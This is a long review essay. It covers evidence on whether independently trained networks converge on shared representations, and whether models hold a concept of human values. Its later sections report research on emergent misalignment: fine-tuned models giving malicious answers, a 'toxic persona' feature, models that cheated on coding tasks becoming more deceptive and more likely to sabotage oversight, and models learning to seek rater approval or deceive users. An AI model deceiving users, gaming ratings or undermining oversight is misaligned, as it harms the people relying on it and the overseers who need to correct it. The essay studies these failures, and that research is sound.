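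Natural latents depend only on the data, so in principle researchers could calculate them before training a network and use them to predict which concepts it will represent. In practice this is hard, because the number of possible joint states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Condensation can score a proposed set of latents, but it doesn't provide a way to find a good one. A feasible first test would be to choose pairs of passages from the same documents, look for variables that can be inferred from either passage alone, and measure how much of the information the passages share is explained by those variables. Researchers could then train several networks and check whether each one represents the variables that come closest to meeting both conditions for a natural latent.

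## Measured agreement between independently trained networks

Researchers have measured whether separately trained networks represent the same inputs as similar. Much of this work tests the Platonic representation hypothesis. It is a looser test than checking whether networks meet the conditions of the theorems on shared concepts, which nobody has done for large networks.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

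Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Under the hypothesis, images and text are like the shadows, and more capable networks recover more of the reality behind them.

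Their measure compares lists of nearest neighbours. The researchers gave images to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. For each image, they listed the k images closest to it in the vision model's activity, and the k images whose captions were closest to its own caption in the language model's activity. The score is the average share of entries the two lists have in common. The table shows a made-up example in which k is 2 and each model places five images on a line.

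| Image | Position in vision model | Position in language model | Nearest in vision | Nearest in language | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 0 | Husky, cat | Husky, cat | 2 |
| Husky | 1 | 5 | Wolf, cat | Cat, sofa | 1 |
| Cat | 3 | 6 | Husky, wolf | Husky, sofa | 1 |
| Sofa | 8 | 8 | Armchair, cat | Armchair, cat | 2 |
| Armchair | 9 | 9 | Sofa, cat | Sofa, cat | 2 |

The lists share 8 of 10 entries, for a score of 0.8. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random lists would score 0.5 on average. That average is k/(n − 1), where k is the length of each list and n is the number of images.

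Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on many recognition tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, scoring each pair of models by the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that they had in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for random lists of neighbours. The researchers left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

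*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* suggests three pressures towards convergence. A network that must do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks. Only the third resembles efficient coding. The second depends on networks having ample capacity, whereas efficient coding theory derives features from limits on capacity.

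The paper also derives what the shared representation might be. Some networks learn by deciding whether two observations occurred close together. In the ideal case, the inner product of the two observations' vectors equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant, much as in word2vec. If every event has exactly one image and one description, the images and the descriptions have the same co-occurrence statistics, so a network trained on the images and one trained on the descriptions learn the same similarities.

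A study of colour gives this argument some support. Huh and colleagues counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs. The arrangement of colours they calculated from these counts resembled both human colour perception and the arrangement in language models. But many events don't correspond to exactly one image and one description. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that it is hard to find a picture that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

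### Correcting for the size of the networks

Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs, not just the nearest ones. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher scores even when they agree no better than smaller ones.

Width and depth can both inflate measured agreement. In a simple random model, CKA calculated from a fixed number of inputs provably approaches 1 as layers get wider, even if the true agreement is much lower. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, so the best match may be high by chance.

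To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and again recorded the best score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this at least 200 times and found a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, while a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

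They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the model families in the original study. The table shows how strongly agreement correlated with the language models' capability. The Procrustes figures are based on 48 of these pairs.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
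| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a global arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance is linked to similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to.

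### Which items are related, and how closely

Unlike the nearest-neighbour measure, the global measures cover all pairs of items and require similarities or distances to match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences.

They built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that the two models' trees have in common. In the five-image example, both trees link the wolf to the husky, the husky to the cat, the cat to the sofa and the sofa to the armchair. The score is therefore 1, even though the wolf is five times as far from the husky in the language model as in the other.

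You et al. tested 12 language models and 17 vision models, again making 204 pairs. After calibration, all pairs agreed more than expected by chance on both neighbours and links, and agreement generally rose with capability. The neighbour and link scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. Networks therefore converge globally as well as locally on which items are related.

The researchers then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the models. After putting the distances d₁ and d₂ on a common scale, they multiplied each match by

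exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where a smaller τ is stricter. (This τ is unrelated to the threshold above.)

| τ | Credit if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour agreement that remains | Link agreement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the rule gets stricter, and distances that differed by about a sixth on average, with wide variation, would produce roughly these figures. The link between agreement and capability also weakened as the rule got stricter, which is stronger evidence. More capable networks agree better on which items are related, but their agreement on exact distances improves much less. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

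Predictions from efficient coding about which items a network groups together may hold for many networks, while predictions of the exact distances between items may hold for only one.

### Coarse and fine agreement

A pool of 1,024 images can test only coarse agreement. The closest match to a particular sports car may be any other car, because the pool contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the pool to 15 million images. The agreement score between a vision model and a language model, based on ten nearest neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools.

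Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the pool grew when the neighbour lists always covered 1% of it. The models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. For a given car, the vision model's closest match might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be the same model of car in a different pose.

In a second experiment, Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree most on the largest components of their representations. They used ImageNet photographs with captions of about 500 words, and compared how two models rank the distances between all pairs of items. The rank correlation between vision and language models was about 0.55 for the full representations and 0.75 for only the three largest components of each. Models of the same kind also agreed on the smaller components, so those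 components were not noise.

This result fits reverse water-filling if images and text share their largest sources of variation but not their smaller ones. Two small systems would then represent the same features, and extra capacity would add features that differ between them. But Koepke and colleagues found the components in trained networks instead of calculating them from the data beforehand, so they did not predict them.

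The shared part may need more dimensions when agreement is measured by nearest neighbours. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions captured most of the agreement. Agreement collapsed when they compressed the representations to far fewer dimensions.

The two studies also reached different conclusions about whether agreement still rises with capability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia images and found that recent models no longer followed the trend when capability was measured by reasoning benchmarks. Herbst and colleagues tested 21 language models on several sets of images. The correlation between agreement and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.66 for detailed captions written by people, 0.59 for the same captions cut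 to a tenth of their length, 0.46 for Wikipedia captions, and 0.26 for short synthetic captions. So the original trend probably continues when captions contain enough visual information. But Herbst and colleagues also used pools of 1,024 images, so their result concerns coarse agreement. They found no significant link between agreement and scores on a mathematics test.

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models will not close the gap between image and text representations, because images and text contain different information. For example, two city scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96 as images, but their captions had a similarity of only 0.44. They also tested models on 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Every text model ranked the right answer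 in its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. This test favours text, since a handful of photographs can't show much of what defines a country.

The other main figure is harder to interpret. The mismatch in similarities between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times the mismatch between two text models. But the mismatch between two vision models trained by different methods, DINOv3 and CLIP, was 10.9 times as large. This measure therefore depends at least as much on the training method as on the type of data.

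### Agreement with brains and human judgement

Evolution and experience shaped the brain without the training procedures used for artificial networks, so it provides an independent comparison. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed that image networks trained to recognise objects can predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area in monkeys. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict that, if brains share the representation that models are approaching, whatever moves models towards it should also make them more similar to brains.

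Joséphine Raugel and colleagues tested this for vision in 2025. They trained versions of DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training and type of image, and compared them with recordings of people's brain activity. Larger size and longer training increased similarity to the brain, and networks trained on ordinary photographs were more similar to it than those trained on satellite images or images of cells. The results support the prediction about scale, but they also show that training on the kinds of things people see makes a network more like the human brain.

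Agreement with people's judgements is similarly incomplete. The language model that Xu and colleagues tested matched people least well on colour, texture and shape. In 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues found that people choosing the odd one out of three pictures relied mainly on what the objects were, while an image network relied more on the objects' appearance. Each model was weakest on the properties that its training data conveyed least directly.

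### Features that networks share but people do not

Networks can share features that people can't see. The classic evidence comes from adversarial attacks, in which the same change, too small for people to notice, often causes errors in several networks.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues explained this in 2019 with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that a trained network would assign it to another class, then labeled it with that class. In one version, every class had a fixed replacement, so altered dogs might all be labeled "cat". Every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images classified about 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

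The visible features of the training images would have led the network to the wrong answers, so it must have learned from the tiny changes. These changes contain patterns that occur in photographs of each class, and Ilyas and colleagues called the patterns non-robust features. Because they are real regularities in the data, they fit the claim that networks learn the statistics of the world. But they count against the claim that people and networks will use the same features.

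In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to make a classifier's features more like human ones. They gave it several versions of each image at different resolutions and combined the predictions of several layers. When they searched for image changes that would alter the classifier's answer, the changes often looked to people like the new class. They also reported that the classifier strongly resisted attacks, but later that year Jie Zhang and colleagues overcame most of that resistance with stronger attacks. The classifier therefore still relied on some features that people don't see, even though many of its errors made sense to them.

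Another test uses model metamers, artificial inputs that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a natural input. If a network ignores the same details as people, its metamers should look or sound like the original to them. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for many vision and hearing networks. People usually could not recognise the ones made from late layers, and other networks often couldn't either. So each network ignores some differences that affect what people and other networks recognise. How recognisable a network's metamers were also had little to do with how well the network predicted brain responses, so a network can score high on brain comparisons and still differ greatly from people in what it ignores.

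Training networks to resist adversarial changes made their metamers easier for people to recognise. In efficient coding terms, this training changes the error measure, because the network must also avoid errors caused by small changes to the input. Predicting human-like features may therefore require the right error measure as well as the right image statistics.

Networks can also produce the same output with very different internals. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture by calculating the colour at every position. People had bred some of these networks on a website by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked. The researchers then trained other networks to draw the same pictures using gradient descent. In one bred network, changing a single weight opened and closed the mouth of a skull. In the network trained to draw the same skull, parts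 of the picture that belonged together did not change together. The study is weak evidence about large models because each network learned only one picture, but it shows that networks can behave the same way without representing the same concepts.

### Competing explanations

Agreement could come from the shared world, from shared human-made data, from similar architectures or from a shared pressure to compress. Agreement alone also wouldn't show what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature becomes active for horses and for cows seen at night. It might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow at night". Correlation-based measures can't distinguish these readings, even if two networks have the same feature. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*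 (2026) accepts that representations agree but rejects the Platonic reading. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

The best theoretical case for the shared world comes from Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They study networks that learn from pairs of inputs, giving the two inputs in each pair similar vectors while keeping the vectors as a whole spread out. They prove that an image network and a text network that learn from pairs relating the same scenes will learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that each network has only one best solution apart from rotations and training finds it. The proof also assumes that an image or caption fully determines the scene, but real captions do not.

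The choice of pairs matters because a network keeps what the two members of each pair have in common. Suppose the members have a correlation of 0.9 for one property of the scene, 0.7 for another and 0.8 for the writer's choice of words. A network with two dimensions will represent the first property and the choice of words. If the pairs instead contain captions by different writers, the correlation for word choice drops to zero, and the network will represent both properties of the scene. The pairs therefore determine which information the network keeps, much as the target does in the information bottleneck.

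Balestriero and LeCun tested this with text models trained on the same text collection. A model trained on pairs of texts about the same image needed 21.6 million samples to reach an agreement score of 0.109 with a vision model. A model trained on next-token prediction needed 900 million to reach 0.111. With more data, a paired model with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, above Qwen2.5-72B's 0.154. A shared world and shared text are therefore not enough to determine how well two networks agree. The paired model also has some extra information, because its training data identifies which texts describe the same image.

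Human-made data could explain much of the agreement too. People choose what to photograph and what to mention in a caption, and these choices affect both kinds of model. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to produce agreement on broad categories. The effect of architecture is harder to assess because most models in these comparisons are transformers. The brain isn't a transformer, so architecture alone can't explain why some networks resemble it.

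Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that compression is the common cause. In their theory, a shortcut, such as using grass to recognise cows, may take few bits to store but uses extra bits whenever it fails. Suppose a cow detector takes 1,000 more bits to store than a grass detector, and the shortcut uses 2 extra bits for each cow away from grass. After more than 500 such cows, the cow detector uses fewer bits in total. Systems that encounter many settings should therefore converge on features that work in all of them.

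The theory explains why compression might produce more than a list of convenient correlations. But the features that Ilyas and colleagues found work well on ordinary photographs and fail only when someone deliberately alters an image. A network that never sees altered images gains nothing by dropping these features, so compression could make networks agree on features that people do not represent.

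The four explanations predict different results if researchers change one factor and keep the others as similar as possible.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shared world | The statistics of an artificial world that one network sees as images and another as text | Both networks change their groupings in the same way |
| Human-made data | Replace people's photographs with footage from cameras moving at random through the same places | Agreement with language models falls |
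| Architecture | Train very different architectures on the same data to the same accuracy | Agreement falls |
| Compression | Vary capacity, or how often shortcuts fail during training | Agreement changes even when accuracy on ordinary data does not |

Dittrich and Kinne propose a version of the last experiment. They would keep the data and architecture fixed, vary how conditions change during training, and measure the network's similarity to the brain. If accuracy on ordinary data predicts this similarity just as well without a measure of compression, their theory adds nothing.

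Efficient coding should also predict where networks stop agreeing. Before training, researchers could calculate the largest components of a set of images and of its captions, and find which ones the two sets share. They would then predict that vision and language models agree on the shared components and diverge on the rest. Testing the finer components would require a pool of millions of items, and metamers could show whether people share them too.

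## The concept of good and the case for value learning

Most comparisons between networks concern visible things such as dogs and cars. Value learning, which means training an AI to pursue what people want, would require the AI to share our concept of what people value, which is less visible.

### Alignment by default

John Wentworth set out the hopeful version of this idea in 2020 in *Alignment By Default*, which considers whether ordinary training could produce an AI that pursues human values. The argument has four steps:

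1. People's values affect what they do, so a model that predicts people well must contain information about their values.
2. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain this information too, but nobody could find it there. Real systems can't track every molecule, so they need summaries.
3. Networks trained only to predict often represent trees with a single neuron or direction, even though trees are biologically messy. If human values are also a natural abstraction, networks should represent them in a similarly simple form.
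4. Developers then train the system on data about what people want. The system can do well by using the concept it already has, so it might adopt that concept as its goal.

Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that networks end up with a simple representation of human values and, if they do, a 10–20% chance that the last step works. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, because the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors. He later explained that the 70% was for whether the things people care about are natural abstractions, and raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure about values themselves, partly because they differ between cultures.

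*Convergence of abstractions* describes a more deliberate version of the last step, in which engineers build an optimiser around a model's representation of human values. It presents this as one stage of a longer process, not as a complete plan for safety.

Value learning by this route depends on three separate questions: whether the model represents a concept of human values, whether that concept still matches ours in situations unlike the training data, and whether the system acts on it.

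### Where efficient coding supports the argument

Efficient coding gives the most support to the second step. A concept of what people value saves bits whenever it helps to predict what someone will say or do, which happens often in text. A model with limited capacity should therefore keep some information about values. But it needs only the distinctions that improve its predictions, and these may not be the ones that matter most to us.

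The theory gives less support to the third step. Like the theorem on natural latents, it doesn't determine the format of the information, so a model could hold everything relevant without having a simple direction for human values.

Efficiency could help or hurt the fourth step. Any record of what people want is a proxy, because the people who rate an AI's answers make mistakes and can overlook problems. A system trained on ratings could learn to pursue what people value or what raters approve of. Wentworth hoped that noisy data would hide the difference, so the system would use the concept it already had.

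As a made-up example, suppose the system already has a concept of human values, and describing the raters' habits would take 10,000 extra bits but save 0.1 bits per rating. Beyond 100,000 ratings, modeling the raters gives a shorter total description than using the existing concept alone. Very few ratings would not identify human values either, because they would fit many other concepts too. Wentworth acknowledged that there may be no dataset good enough to identify human values but too poor to reveal how people collected it.

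The calculation also assumes that the system has no ready-made concept of what people approve of. A model trained on human text probably has one, since it must predict reviews, arguments and compliments. This concept would require no extra bits and would fit the ratings better, so an efficient learner would choose it from the start.

Developers could try several training objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well. Wentworth expected this to fail mainly through deception, because it favours systems that are good at appearing to work. The deception need not be intentional.

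### Moral concepts in language models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest evidence that models represent moral concepts. The study covers 14 models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and uses moral foundations theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

The researchers gave the models short scenarios about each concern. To find a direction for fairness, for example, they took the average activity for the fairness scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing the models the labels. The directions distinguished the posts in line with human judgements. These directions were already present after pretraining, and later training changed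 only some of the structure. Adding a direction to a model's activity also shifted its moral judgements in the expected way.

These results show that models represent which moral concern a text raises, but a model could do this without representing what is right. Two people can agree that a dispute is about fairness and disagree about who is being unfair. The readouts in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) have a similar limitation. They learn to distinguish sentences about a moral concern from matched neutral sentences, so they detect moral content rather than goodness.

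Yu and colleagues see the separate directions as evidence against theories that reduce all morality to harm. If they are right, "good" may not have a direction of its own. But separate directions can still share a component. If every pair of five directions had a cosine similarity of 0.5, each would have a similarity of about 0.77 with their average. A model could then distinguish the five concerns and also have a general moral direction.

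There is also more than one concept a model could learn. Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025) distinguishes what people actually yearn for from "Goodness", by which he means the messages people spread about what others should value. Text contains evidence of both, but writers state the messages openly, while readers often have to infer the yearnings.

Commenters on the essay questioned this distinction. One pointed out that people absorb many social norms so thoroughly that they sincerely want to follow them. Another imagined a sadist who enjoys torturing animals but has learned that it is wrong. By Wentworth's definitions, the cruelty is part of this person's values, while the restraint is part only of Goodness. Wentworth accepted that if nearly everyone enjoyed such cruelty, by their own values they should practise it. Developers would therefore have to decide which concept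 they want before they could direct a system toward it.

### Natural and convergent concepts

Even if today's models share our concept of good, why they share it affects how long the agreement will last. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 essay, compares shared concepts to the similar shapes that sharks and dolphins evolved because both needed to swim fast. But those shapes also depend on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look quite different.

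The essay argues that learners develop the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments. Visiting aliens would probably share our arithmetic and geometry because they live under the same physics. If they also studied human data, they would probably acquire concepts such as money and promises. This claim is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis because it is compatible with the agreement disappearing when the architecture, data or training changes.

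Some people believe Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 has learned a natural concept of good. If so, letting such systems make important decisions would be safer. If the concept is only convergent, it could match ours in nearly every ordinary case and still fail when a powerful system optimises for it. The essay compares this failure to adversarial attacks on image classifiers. It leaves open which account of good is correct.

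One commenter replied that the distinction is less clear because almost every learner is under pressure to predict well and save resources. If agreement requires further shared pressures, the hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting. The same commenter guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction for every agent but may be one for agents trying to predict people. If so, an agent could learn the concept from a large enough sample of human behaviour, but not from studying stars or rocks.

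This possibility is encouraging for language models, which learn from human text. But the agreement would then depend on the training data, and developers could change the data or rely more on other kinds of training. The essay gives this as a reason for caution about doing more reinforcement learning after pretraining.

Another reply was that human moral instincts evolved to suit intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Human cultures might therefore share a concept of good that intelligent insects living in colonies would lack.

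Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, gives a different reason for doubt. Wentworth suggested in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about natural abstraction, and gave Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right about it. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts about actions, and the least for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. For example, people call something "easy to understand" if it takes them little effort, but an AI with nothing like effort may have no such category.

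Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, in that much of what people value involves their own feelings, such as delight and pain, or control over their own future. Another participant in the discussion replied that predicting people also requires a model of how they work inside. Treating people as pursuing goals predicts them efficiently, so a good predictor should represent those goals fairly explicitly. Efficient coding favours this reply for models trained on human text, but only for the parts of human values that affect what people write.

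The AI safety researchers David Dalrymple and Gabriel Alfour debated in 2026 whether models have already found a natural concept of good. In *Dialogue*, Dalrymple argued that they acquired one somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks the most efficient way for a model to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and then make them more coherent. According to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he also thinks some models are already good enough that their reflection and self-improvement would more likely than not benefit humanity.

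Alfour replied that neither people nor models have found such a concept. He expected anyone who had found it to be able to answer hard questions, such as how to write a better constitution, but models give contradictory answers depending on how the prompt is worded. Dalrymple conceded that models often try to deceive users and do not reliably act on the concept. His claim is hard for others to check because his confidence came largely from long conversations with models, and he said that question-and-answer benchmarks cannot measure the concept at all.

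### Rare differences and strong optimisation

A model could learn a version of good that differs slightly from ours. Suppose the two versions lead to different predictions on one token in a million, and the correct version saves one bit on each of those tokens. Over 10 trillion tokens of training text, it saves 10 million bits. For an ideal learner, which compares every hypothesis by how well it predicts, this is overwhelming evidence in favor of the correct version. Even if that version took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would be ahead after a billion tokens.

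The correct version of the concept of good saves a network only a millionth of a bit per token. A concept that occurs on one token in 1,000 and saves 0.1 bits each time saves 100 times as much. A network with limited capacity should therefore represent thousands of such concepts before it refines its concept of good, and gradient descent may never produce the correct version.

If the two versions make the same predictions on all of the training text, even an ideal learner can't use the text to choose between them. An efficient code would not represent the difference, because doing so would not shorten the encoding of the text. Which version the network learns then depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the details of training.

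Rare differences matter more when a system searches hard for the best action. Suppose the network's version of good misjudges one action in a million and rates those actions above all others. A system that considers one action at random will almost never choose a misjudged one, but a system that picks the highest-rated action will choose one whenever its search includes any.

| Actions considered | Chance of choosing a mistaken one |
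|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The assumption that the mistakes get the highest ratings is pessimistic. If the network rated them like any other actions, searching harder would not make them more likely to be chosen. But a search for highly rated actions finds overrated ones as well as excellent ones, so a concept can pass many ordinary tests and still be unsafe to optimise.

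Developers can make a network more likely to represent the correct version by adding examples of the relevant cases to the training text. If these cases became 1,000 times as common, the correct version would save a thousandth of a bit per token, more than the common concept in the comparison saves. But developers can add examples only for the differences they have thought of.

### A direction for bad character

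The best evidence that models have a broad moral concept comes from training them to behave badly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on wrong advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

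The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after this training. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested each by adding it to the original model. Ten had especially strong effects. Adding the strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed their misalignment.

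Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another model, o3-mini. The model received only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Efficient coding offers a plausible explanation. Strengthening one existing feature for bad characters may be a simpler change than learning to give bad advice about cars while behaving well everywhere else. However, Wang and colleagues found the feature by searching a trained model, so this explanation came after the fact.

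Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to predicting misalignment. They recorded models' activity on test questions before any harmful training, and used it to predict how misaligned the answers to those questions would be afterwards. This suggests the pattern of misalignment depends partly on what the model has already learned. But the method requires a trained network, so the prediction can't be made from text statistics alone.

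*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looks for the origin of such features in text. In four open models, harmful training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and characters used to get around safety rules. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

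Fiction could therefore have given the models a coarse concept of a villain, but the opposite of that concept is not a complete concept of good. A person can avoid behaving like a villain and still not know how to weigh honesty against kindness. Bad behaviour also doesn't always come with a broadly bad character. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

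Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very fast recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the answers were similar in length, models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. The paper found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the change, so the villain direction may not be a fixed part of every model.

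### Concept and motive

A system can represent what people value without wanting the same things. As one reply to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out, people have concepts of complete selfishness and complete altruism, but hardly anyone is completely selfish or altruistic. The commenter who expects good predictors to represent human goals explicitly also sees little reason why an AI would adopt those goals. Efficient coding theory concerns what a system represents, so it does not predict which goals the system will pursue.

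A better concept of human values could even make a badly motivated system more dangerous, because knowing exactly what people approve of would make it easier for the system to appear good.

Yudkowsky suspects that his main disagreement with others is about this step. He doubts that current methods can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders choose, even if it has a suitable concept. Wentworth replied in the same discussion that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. One of his hopes is "retargeting the search", finding the part of a network that searches for plans and giving it a chosen goal. Wentworth was therefore no longer relying mainly on the last step of his original argument in *Alignment By Default*.

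Language models show a similar gap between concept and behaviour. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written stories about villains, the models did not reliably become misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did misalign them. A model may learn what villains are like from stories, but learn to act like one from being trained to answer as one. The artificial text may also have differed from the stories in other ways, so format is not the only possible explanation.

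A model's description of itself is not a reliable guide to its behaviour either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems.

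Steering experiments show that changing the strength of a representation can affect a model's answers, but they don't show what the model pursues when nobody intervenes. To test that, researchers would need situations in which acting on human values leads to a different choice from seeking approval. They would also need to know the right answer independently of the ratings used in training, which gets harder as questions go beyond what people can judge.
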